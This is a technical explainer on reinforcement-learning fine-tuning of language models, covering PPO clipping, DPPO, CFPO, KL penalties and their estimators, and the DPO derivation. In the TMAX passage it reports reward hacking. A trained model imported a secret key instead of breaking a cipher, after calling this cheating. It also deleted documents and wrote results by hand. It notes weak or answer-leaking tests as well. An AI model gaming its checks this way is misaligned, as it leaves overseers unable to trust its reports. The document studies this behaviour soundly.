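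Clipping makes the probability of a rare but useful token rise slowly. If clipping held exactly, the probability would take at least 26 batches to rise from 0.001 to 0.1. The policy would also have to sample the token in each of those batches, in an answer with a positive advantage, even though it initially chooses the token only once in a thousand times.

The danger is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When it collapses, the policy writes nearly the same answer every time, and GRPO gets little training signal because identical answers earn identical rewards.

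*DAPO* (2025) proposed Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit separately from the lower one. DAPO, short for decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization, is a variant of GRPO. *DAPO* found that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. It raised that limit to give such tokens more room and left the lower one at 0.2, on the reasoning that widening the lower limit would drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. An upper limit of 0.28, common in later experiments, lets a token's probability rise from 0.001 to 0.00128 and cuts the 26 batches in the example to 19. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used Clip-Higher in a prolonged training run and found that it helped preserve entropy.

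Clip-Higher has little effect when each batch gets only one or two updates because, as *STARE* (2026) notes, the ratios stay close to 1 and clipping rarely occurs. Clipping's limit on rare tokens is only part of the cause of entropy collapse. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages produced the most severe collapse, while training only on those with zero or negative advantages kept entropy high.

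Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested how clipping affects rare tokens. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using GRPO with Clip-Higher, then removed the clipping limits for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. Removing both limits worked best, and the model learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but did not speed up learning significantly. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell. This fits the DAPO developers' warning about widening the lower limit alone, but their own change, raising the upper limit, was not the main source of speed in this experiment.

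The clipped tokens were often ones the model was undecided about. Such tokens may matter more than their number suggests. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on maths did better on a coding test when only the 10% or 20% of tokens with the highest entropy contributed to the gradient than when all tokens did. Qi and colleagues also list the tokens that GRPO clipped most often, highlighting numbers and words such as "Wait" and "Since". This is weaker evidence, because the lists also include commas and "the", and they do not correct for how common each token is.

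### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Language-model training usually uses a fast inference engine to generate answers and a separate training engine to compute gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers and perform some calculations differently. The ratio ρ may therefore differ from 1 before any update.

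Rare tokens are again the most affected. If one engine computes a probability of 0.0001 and the other 0.0002, the ratio is 2, although the difference is only 0.0001. Clipping may then block the token's update because of a rounding error. The mismatch is a particular concern in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. The two engines may route the same token to different sub-networks. Rollout router replay records the inference engine's routing and repeats it in the training engine.

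Many training programs recompute the old probabilities with the training engine and use those in the ratio. Every ratio then starts at exactly 1, but clipping no longer accounts for the difference between the training engine's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the answers.

Asynchronous training makes the gap larger. To keep processors busy, the inference engine continues generating answers while the trainer updates the model, so an answer may come from a policy that is several updates old. The ratio then reflects both rounding errors and real changes in the policy. These errors have more time to build up in a long run, and many recent runs omit the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow until training collapsed in several runs that took only four gradient steps per batch. They did not measure how much asynchronous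 sampling adds to the mismatch.

Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should have reached nearly 100% accuracy on them. Two methods with no limit on the update collapsed, even at the very low learning rates usual for language models. A version of PPO's clipping that used probabilities recomputed by the trainer also collapsed, as did a previously stable method when they switched it to recomputed probabilities. Using the inference engine's probabilities also saves about 25% of the training computation, because the trainer does not have to recompute them.

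### Masking by estimated divergence

Qi and colleagues propose divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which decides whether to block a token's update by how much probability has moved, instead of by the token's probability ratio ρ. They prefer to measure this movement by the total variation between the old and new distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the tokens' probabilities. Total variation also equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy, so PPO's clipping can be seen as using a very noisy estimate of it from a single token.

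A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, although it has gained only about 0.01. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has lost 0.19, but its ratio of 0.81 is still inside the usual clipping range.

Computing the total variation over a whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version of DPPO uses only the change in the sampled token's probability. If this change exceeds a threshold and is in the direction that the token's advantage favours, the token contributes nothing to the gradient. The table compares the range in which a token still contributes under each rule.

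| Old probability | Clipping at 0.2 | Upper limit raised to 0.28 | DPPO, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0.0008 to 0.00128 | 0 to 0.201 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.128 | 0 to 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |

At this threshold, which Qi and colleagues used in most of their large experiments, DPPO lets the probabilities of rare tokens change far more than clipping does, but its limit on common tokens is no tighter. Its advantage over clipping in those runs must therefore come mostly from the looser limit on rare tokens. A second version, which measures the change as a KL divergence with a threshold of 0.05, does limit common tokens more tightly. If a token's probability started at 0.99, this version blocks further decreases once it falls below about 0.92, whereas clipping allows it to fall to 0.79.

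Qi and colleagues trained on about 13,000 maths problems in five settings, four with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and one with an 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both versions of DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and finished with better results in all five settings, and the GRPO run collapsed in one. DPPO beat the other methods even when they used router replay and it did not.

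To find which updates cause collapse, Qi and colleagues also started from a method with no limit and blocked only tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although such tokens made up no more than 0.5% of the updates. Blocking only falls of 0.8 or more did not stabilise it. The researchers suggest that pushing down tokens to which the model assigns a high probability may damage its learned knowledge. But ordinary clipping would also block a fall of 0.5, because the ratio would be 0.5 or lower. The experiment therefore shows why some limit is necessary, but the evidence that clipping is the wrong limit comes from the larger runs.

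DPPO also has a theoretical justification, but the bound is loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the expected reward improves by at least the surrogate's gain minus 2T(T − 1)D², where T is the answer's length in tokens and D is the largest total variation at any point. For a 1,000-token answer, D must be below about 0.0007 to keep the subtracted term below 1. The thresholds in the experiments were over 200 times higher, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that those updates improve the policy.

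The simplest version can also miss changes among tokens that the policy did not sample. In the earlier example with three tokens, it would measure no change, while the true total variation is 0.2. A fuller version tracks the 20 most probable tokens, which covered 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run, but it performed about as well as the simple one. Because DPPO only blocks gradients, updates from other tokens can still move a blocked token's probability further from the old policy. *TROLL* (2025) avoids this by enforcing a KL limit around the old policy. It replaces any new distribution outside the limit with the closest one inside it.

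DPPO does not prevent over-optimisation either. In an RLHF experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, it reached a reward score of 51 after 150 steps, compared with 37 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares the answers with those of a fixed competitor, DPPO's length-corrected win rate was 80.9% and GRPO's was 77.1%. DPPO's reward rose to 70 by step 450, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval.

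### A penalty in place of clipping

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, address the flat objective instead. Their method, CFPO, replaces the clipped term for each token with

ρ · A − |A| · (ρ − 1)² / (2ε).

For an advantage of +1 and ε = 0.2, the CFPO objective peaks at 1.1 when the ratio is 1.2. It falls to 1.075 at a ratio of 1.3, so the gradient pulls the ratio back. This works much like Wang and colleagues' rollback, except that the penalty begins as soon as the ratio leaves 1. The penalty still depends on the ratio, so a token with a probability of 0.001 is still pulled towards 0.0012 at most. CFPO therefore adds the restoring force that clipping lacks, but it doesn't correct the unequal treatment of rare and common tokens, which DPPO addresses.

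CFPO and GRPO are equivalent with a single update per batch. In tests on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, GRPO collapsed at 8 passes over each batch for the two smaller models and at 16 for the largest. CFPO remained stable at 8 passes for all three but broke down at 16 for the smallest and largest. The methods had similar scores on a set of harder maths problems, but CFPO did worse on school maths with two of the three models, partly because the models trained with it gave more answers that were unfinished or in the wrong language.

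Reusing the same answers did more harm than splitting fresh ones into smaller batches. GRPO collapsed with eight passes over the same data, but not with up to eight updates on separate parts of a fresh batch. The two effects added up, so four passes could cause a collapse when the batch was also split into smaller parts.

For RLHF, Çağatan and colleagues tested CFPO against RLOO on an 8-billion-parameter model. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt, and in this test it used the clipped objective.

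| Measure | SFT model | RLOO with clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on six ability tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| AlpacaEval wins, % | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval wins, corrected for length, % | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |

CFPO lost much less of the SFT model's ability than clipped RLOO did, and its answers did not grow longer during training as RLOO's did. But Çağatan and colleagues kept the default settings for both methods, and CFPO makes smaller updates at the same settings, so a lower learning rate or a smaller ε might have given RLOO some of the same benefit.

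### What applies to PPO with a value model

The evidence on ratios that move outside the clipping range and on code-level details comes from PPO itself. The language-model experiments on rare tokens, engine mismatch and repeated use of a batch all used GRPO, RLOO or similar methods, which have no value model. Qi and colleagues count GRPO as a form of PPO because they define PPO by its clipped loss.

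The limits on rare tokens are the same in PPO as in GRPO, since they depend only on ρ and ε. The two engines also disagree regardless of how advantages are calculated. But collapse may be more or less frequent in PPO. GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same negative advantage, including very probable tokens that had nothing to do with the mistake. In PPO, an accurate value model would give many of those tokens an advantage near zero, which could prevent some of the large falls in probability that Qi and colleagues linked to collapse, though an inaccurate value model would add its own errors.

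## How PPO is held near the reference model

Clipping does not limit how far the policy moves over a whole run, because it measures change from the old policy, which is updated at every iteration. If ten iterations in a row each raise a token's probability by a factor of 1.2, the most that clipping encourages at ε = 0.2, the probability grows by a factor of about 6.2, for example from 0.01 to 0.062. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so ten equal steps in one direction produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step.

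The KL penalty therefore keeps the policy close to a second model, the reference model, which stays fixed. Some KL penalties instead measure departure from the policy that generated the batch. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO runs on models trained from scratch use a penalty of this kind, with a weight of 0.04, because these models have no separate reference. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end. That result concerns the size of updates and does not show whether a reference model helps.

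### The penalty inside the reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. They replaced the reward model's score r(x, y) with

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Averaged over the policy's own answers, the second term is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), so PPO pursues the shared objective. Because log-probabilities add up along an answer, the program can charge each token separately:

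−β · (log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)).

The last token also receives the reward model's score. Suppose β is 0.1, the score is 1 and the answer has three tokens.

| Token | Probability under the policy | Under the reference | Log of the ratio | Reward for this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 1 − 0.23 = 0.77 |

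The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it less probability than the reference does. A token's advantage also includes the rewards that come after it, so the third token's penalty lowers the first token's advantage too if the first token led towards an unlikely continuation. GRPO's penalty is in the loss and acts only on the token that departs from the reference.

The penalty −β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals β times the policy's entropy plus β times the average log-probability of its answers under the reference. The entropy term corresponds to one usual reason for the penalty, keeping answers varied, and the log-probability term to the other, keeping answers where the reward model is reliable. Because labellers in their style experiments judged only style, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move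 further from the reference on a sentiment task, its reward rose and its text became less natural.

### Why the penalty uses the policy's own answers

Suppose training leads the policy to a strange answer that the reward model scores too highly. The reference model would produce this answer once in a billion times. The policy now produces it one time in five, and the probability of every other answer has fallen by a fifth.

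A fixed dataset of normal answers does not contain the strange one, so a test on it would show only that each normal answer had lost 0.22 nats of log-probability, which looks harmless. But a fifth of the policy's own samples are the strange answer, each with a log-ratio of about 19, so KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 3.6 nats. Nobody had to anticipate the strange answer, because the policy produces it and the reference model scores it.

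The penalty is finite, however. At β = 0.05, a penalty of about 19 nats subtracts 0.96 points of reward, so the policy still gains if the reward model overrates the answer by two points. The penalty is much smaller for exploits that the reference model already uses occasionally. If the reference model uses an exploit in 1% of its answers, a policy that uses it every time loses only 4.6 nats, or 0.23 points. The penalty also does little to preserve good answers that the policy has stopped giving, and OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's PPO stage to recover lost abilities.

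Developers also use the measured divergence as a warning sign. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded every PPO run that ended with a divergence above 20, because larger values tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward.

### Estimating the divergence and its gradient

The log-ratio in the reward is one of three common estimators of the KL divergence. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) discussed less noisy alternatives, and researchers now call the three k1, k2 and k3. In the table, u is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's. The table compares the estimators on a choice between two tokens, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. In the first case, the policy has moved slightly, to 0.6 and 0.4, and the true divergence is 0.0201 nats. In the second, it has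 moved to 0.99 and 0.01, and the true divergence is 0.637 nats. The spread is the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate.

| Estimator | Formula | Average, small move | Spread | Average, large move | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log u | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.637 | 0.46 |
| k2 | ½ (log u)² | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 0.307 | 0.74 |
| k3 | u − 1 − log u | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 0.637 | 4.47 |

k1 is right on average, but after a small move its spread is ten times the divergence itself. Yoshihara (2026), in *The Chimera Estimator*, notes that half its samples come out negative, although the divergence never is. k2 has little noise near the reference but is biased, and after the large move it gives less than half the true value. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. This extra term averages exactly zero over the policy's samples, so it introduces no bias, and near the reference it cancels most of the noise.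 Far from the reference it does the opposite. In the second case the rare token has u = 50, and the few samples that contain it dominate the estimate.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average where that average is computable, as it is for the next token at each position.

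All these estimates assume that the samples come from the policy being measured. According to PyTorch's documentation, k3 estimates neither KL divergence when the tokens come from another source. This happens in PPO's inner loop after the first gradient step, because the answers still come from the old policy.

An estimator can also be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) analyzes the effect of putting each estimator in the reward or in the loss. With k1 in the reward, the gradient is on average that of the shared objective. With k1 in the loss, the penalty adds noise to the gradient but has no effect on average. k1 equals log π − log π_ref, and only the first term depends on the parameters being trained, so the reference model drops out of the gradient. The remaining term, ∇ log π, averages zero over the policy's samples because probabilities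 must add up to one.

k3 gives a biased gradient in either place, and k3 in the loss is GRPO's usual penalty. Its gradient for a token is (1 − u) · ∇ log π, which on average is the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), at that position. If the policy overuses a token, u is close to zero and the weight is close to 1, however improbable the token is under the reference. With k1 in the reward, the weight grows with the log-ratio. For a token responsible for all 19 nats in the earlier example, it would be about 19 before the program subtracts a baseline. GRPO's penalty therefore pushes back much less against strange answers than the shared objective implies, and in general it does not lead to the optimum π*.

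### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 8 nats, the measured divergence is 10 and β is 0.05. The relative error is 0.25, which the formula clips to 0.2, so β rises to 0.05 × 1.02 = 0.051. If the divergence were 7 nats, the error would be −0.125 and β would fall to 0.0494. No step changes β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 steps at the fastest. The style runs had roughly 1,950 batches, which was enough for this. The adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper reacted much faster, but it controlled the distance from the old policy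 rather than from the reference model.

A slow controller can react too late. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward for PPO with an adaptive controller and an initial β of 0.05 rose at first, then fell partway through training because the policy had already moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control reached a high reward at a significantly larger divergence. That reward was a reward model's score, so it doesn't show that the answers were better.

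According to Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, most developers who keep the penalty have returned to a small fixed β. TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller.

### Whether two anchors exclude good policies

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that clipping and the reference penalty come into conflict. Clipping confines the next policy to a region around the old one, while the penalty confines it to a region around the reference. As the old policy moves away from the reference, these regions overlap less. A policy with a high reward may then be out of reach even though small, stable steps would lead to it.

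They propose to combine the anchors in one penalty,

β · (α · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_old)),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the reference. This is equivalent to a penalty for departing from a single blended model whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α). As the old policy improves, the blend improves with it.

The argument treats the penalty as a wall, but it is a price, and a policy can pay it if the reward is high enough. Clipping does not fix a final boundary either, since its region moves with the old policy. The combined penalty also has a simpler effect in the long run. He and colleagues show that the best policy for one update is proportional to π_ref^α · π_old^(1−α) · exp(A/β), where A is the advantage. If training settles, the new policy equals the old one, and solving for it gives

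π ∝ π_ref · exp(A / (αβ)).

This is the optimum of the ordinary objective with a weight of αβ in place of β. The old-policy term changes the path training takes and its speed, but with exact optimisation the final policy depends only on the weight on the reference.

He and colleagues tested the idea by training a 7-billion-parameter model to give helpful answers. Dual-PPO uses the combined penalty, and Dual-PPO-Clip adds clipping.

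| | PPO | Dual-PPO | Dual-PPO-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weight on the reference (αβ) | 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Weight on the old policy | 0 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Average reward | 9.07 | 9.52 | 9.58 |
| Wins over the starting model, % | 80.9 | 88.4 | 90.4 |

Both variants beat PPO and earned more reward at a given divergence. But the better variant kept clipping and put 90% of its penalty on the reference. It was almost ordinary PPO with a smaller β, a higher learning rate and fewer passes, which weakens the claim that the two separate anchors were the obstacle. The smaller β is probably not the whole explanation, because the researchers also tried a β of 0.01 when tuning PPO and chose 0.03. The learning rate and the number of passes remain possible causes. The same model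 scored answers during training and judged this comparison, so the test could not detect answers that merely exploited that model's biases.

Their main method, DAR, drops PPO's loss. It samples answers from the current policy and trains the policy to imitate them, giving more weight to answers with a high advantage and less to answers that are improbable under the reference model. With GPT-4-Turbo as a separate judge, DAR won an average of 92.4% of comparisons with the starting model over three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of its lead over GRPO came from summarisation, where it won 98.3% to GRPO's 83.0%. The two were nearly equal on harmlessness. The change of loss seems to account for much of the gain, since reward collapsed in a version that used the same combined penalty with an ordinary policy gradient.

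In experiments by He and colleagues, lowering α, which weakens the tie to the reference model, raised performance and made answers longer. At α = 0, with no reference at all, the policy wrote needlessly long answers and failed to end 8% of them. These results support weakening the tie on these tasks, but not removing it completely.

### Recipes without a reference penalty

Some recent recipes nevertheless omit the KL penalty. Lambert reports that the recipe for GLM-5, a large open-weight Chinese model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. The GLM-5 and Kimi recipes still limit how far the model moves from the policy that generated the answers, by blocking the gradients of tokens whose probabilities differ too much between sampling and training.

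Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller recipe in more detail in *TMAX*. They trained models to do tasks in a computer terminal, where an answer can involve up to 64 commands and 65,536 tokens. The final recipe sets β to zero and uses DPPO instead of clipping. Lambert, who worked on TMAX, says that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team left it out. *TMAX* confirms that β was set to zero but does not compare different penalties, so the size of either effect is unclear.

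Runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Larger groups of answers per task helped, as did computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which reduced the mismatch between the sampling and training engines. Better infrastructure for running the commands sometimes allowed runs that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000. Lambert adds that instability increased when the model took more than ten turns and was absent when it took fewer than five. He concludes that the critical failures in such training now come from drift away from the sampling policy rather than from the starting model. A reference penalty can soften such a collapse, but it doesn't remove the mismatch.

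The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of terminal tasks. It also improved from 72% to 93% on competition maths problems, which it could use the terminal to solve, so the gains from training without the penalty extended beyond the tasks it had practised.

Lambert attributes the change to checkable rewards being much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A program that passes a thorough test is correct however far the policy has drifted, whereas a reward model's score becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. With checkable rewards, the penalty therefore loses its main purpose, but it still discourages correct solutions that the reference model would rarely find, just as it discourages tricks that exploit the reward.

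How far this holds depends on the test. Ivison and colleagues had a language model inspect their original 14,601 training tasks. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to establish that the task was complete, another 10.9% leaked the answer, and only 7.7% had no fault. The same model repaired most of the tasks, and the team dropped the remaining faulty ones. Training on the new set raised the score on an easier version of the benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%. The trained model still cheated occasionally. In one evaluation task, it imported the secret key instead of breaking the cipher, after calling this cheating in its reasoning. In another, it deleted the documents it had to process, created placeholders and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. A reference penalty would have been a weak defence against such tricks if the starting model already used them sometimes.

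Training on human preferences still relies on a learned reward, so the argument for dropping the KL penalty does not apply there. Better control of each update does not replace the penalty either, since DPPO did not prevent over-optimisation in Qi and colleagues' RLHF experiment. Another option is to keep the reward model up to date. Ziegler and colleagues collected new comparisons from the policy as it changed and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Labellers preferred the resulting policy's summaries of Reddit posts to those of a policy trained with a fixed reward model 71% of the time, but the new comparisons made little difference on the style tasks. Both policies were trained with the KL penalty, so the experiment does not show whether new comparisons could replace it.

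## How DPO updates a model, and why it uses an implicit reward

DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, using almost the same loss function as reward model training. This works because the objective DPO shares with PPO has a known optimum, which makes it possible to calculate a reward from the policy itself.

### The problems DPO addresses

PPO depends on a separate reward model. DPO doesn't use one, but it learns from the same comparisons, so mistakes in the labels still affect it.

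PPO also has to sample new answers throughout training, and generating each token requires another pass through the network. If the answer already exists, a single pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens. DPO trains only on existing answers, so each step takes about as much compute as SFT on the same text, plus the reference model's pass.

In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) cite instability as another reason for interest in alternatives to RLHF. PPO also has many settings, and a bad choice can ruin a training run. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO with "virtually no tuning", but later experience only partly supports this claim.

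### From the optimum to a classification loss

The derivation starts from the optimum of the shared objective, π* = π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The first term is easy to compute because it needs only the probability of one answer under two models. The second term contains Z(x). This sum over all possible answers made the optimum impossible to use directly.

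The Bradley–Terry formula, however, depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. If y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, the chance that a labeller prefers y_w is

σ( β · log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

The last step replaces the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and adjusts its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

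−log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ), where r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward r̂ in place of the network's score. It is a classification loss because it trains the model to predict which of two answers a labeller chose.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −115. After some training, the policy gives them −118 and −121. The preferred answer has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 6, so at β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.6. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the preferred answer is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. At the start of training, both implicit rewards were zero and the loss was 0.69. The rewards were zero even though the rejected answer was about 148 times as probable as the preferred one, because the implicit reward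 measures only how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model's.

Dropping the constant loses nothing in theory. In the earlier example with three answers, the rewards were 1, 0 and 0. At β = 1, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy are 0.38, −0.62 and −0.62. Each is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 0.62, so the differences between them are unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all the reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. They also extend the method to rankings of more than two answers, where the constant cancels in the same way.

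The DPO paper also uses the constant β · log Z(x) in its argument about PPO's noisy gradients. Subtracting it from the reward would reduce the noise without changing the best policy, but PPO has to rely on a value model instead, which can be hard to train. DPO needs no such baseline because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

### What each step assumes

Solving for the reward requires β to be positive and the reference model to give every answer a nonzero probability. Language models meet the second condition because their output layer gives every token a nonzero probability.

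The next step assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out the cyclic group preferences described earlier.

The final step relies on a finite set of labels and a neural network with limited flexibility. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes DPO as maximum likelihood estimation of the Bradley–Terry model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines what happens when the network cannot express the true reward. DPO then fits the expressible reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Two datasets with the same underlying preferences but different mixtures of pairs can therefore produce different policies. A reward model with limited flexibility has a similar problem, but DPO can only express rewards that correspond to policies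 the language model can represent.

The derivation does not require the answers to come from any particular model, but Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both answers from the reference model. If the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, they recommend first training a reference model on the preferred answers. Either way, the dataset covers only a tiny share of possible answers, and the model can drift on the rest.

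### The gradient and how slowly it fades

To reduce the loss on one pair, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ).

The last bracket pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. Both log-probabilities can still fall, because they depend on the same parameters.

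The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows as the implicit reward favors the rejected answer more. It starts at 0.5, when both implicit rewards are zero. It is 0.88 when the rejected answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 when the preferred answer's is higher by 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly.

The weight falls to 0.1 when the preferred answer's implicit reward exceeds the rejected answer's by log 9, or about 2.2. Because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 9^(1/β) at that point. The table shows this factor for several values of β. Its last two columns give the change in each token's probability if both answers have 200 tokens and the change is spread evenly over them.

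| β | Growth in the odds before the weight reaches 0.1 | Rise per preferred token | Fall per rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 81 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | about 10⁹⁵ | 73% | 42% |

The factor of 3.5 billion applies to the odds of whole answers, and small changes in token probabilities can multiply to that size over hundreds of tokens. But training does not spread the change evenly across tokens. If the two answers differ in only a few words, most of the change has to come from those words, and their probabilities may have to change enormously before the weight becomes small.

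The weight never reaches zero, so a pair stops moving the model only when something offsets its effect. Suppose ten labellers judge the same pair and nine prefer the first answer. When that answer's lead is log 9, each of the nine labels has a weight of 0.1 and the tenth has a weight of 0.9, so their effects cancel exactly. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so nothing directly opposes that label, and the push in its favour continues to act, but more and more weakly, until training ends.

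β also multiplies the whole gradient, which suggests that a small β means small steps. Optimisers such as Adam and RMSprop largely cancel this effect, because they rescale gradients by their recent size. In practice, β mainly determines how far the odds can move before the weight fades, while the learning rate determines how quickly they move.

Training figures can mislead developers who watch nothing else, because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed rather than how high it is. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a project on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, each pair consisted of a good refusal and the model's own harmful answer. At β = 0.1, the preferred answer's lead in implicit reward reached 1.0, and the implicit reward ordered nearly every pair correctly. Yet the model's generated answers did not change, even on training prompts. A lead of 1.0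 means that the refusal's probability relative to the harmful answer rose by a factor of about 22,000. If a refusal starts out a million times less probable than the harmful answer, it is still 45 times less probable afterwards.

### Training without the weight

The reference model's probabilities do not depend on the parameters being trained, so they affect the update only through the weight. If the weight is fixed at a constant, the reference model disappears from the gradient, and each update simply pushes log π(y_w) up and log π(y_l) down. Because log π(y_l) has no lower bound, training can keep reducing the rejected answer's probability indefinitely.

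Rafailov and colleagues tested this kind of objective under the name "unlikelihood". On prompts asking for summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its answers were generally meaningless. The published evidence for the collapse is two sample outputs, which don't show how often it happens or whether a lower learning rate would prevent it. But the cause is plausible, and it resembles the problem that led to clipping in PPO.

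SLiC-HF, a method from the same period described by Liu and colleagues, uses a fixed margin, rather than a weight that depends on the reference model, to stop training from separating the two answers further. Its ranking loss, max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)), applies a gradient of constant weight until the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by δ nats, and no gradient after that. A second term trains the model to imitate good answers. SLiC-HF thus sets the same target for every pair, regardless of which answer was more probable to begin with. DPO instead measures how far the log-probability gap has moved from its value under the reference model, which connects its loss to the KL penalty in the shared objective.

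### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the simplest task, GPT-2-large was trained to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs for each opening, which gave 150,000 pairs.

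They then trained 22 models with different methods and settings, including DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Every 100 steps, they measured each model's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference. DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

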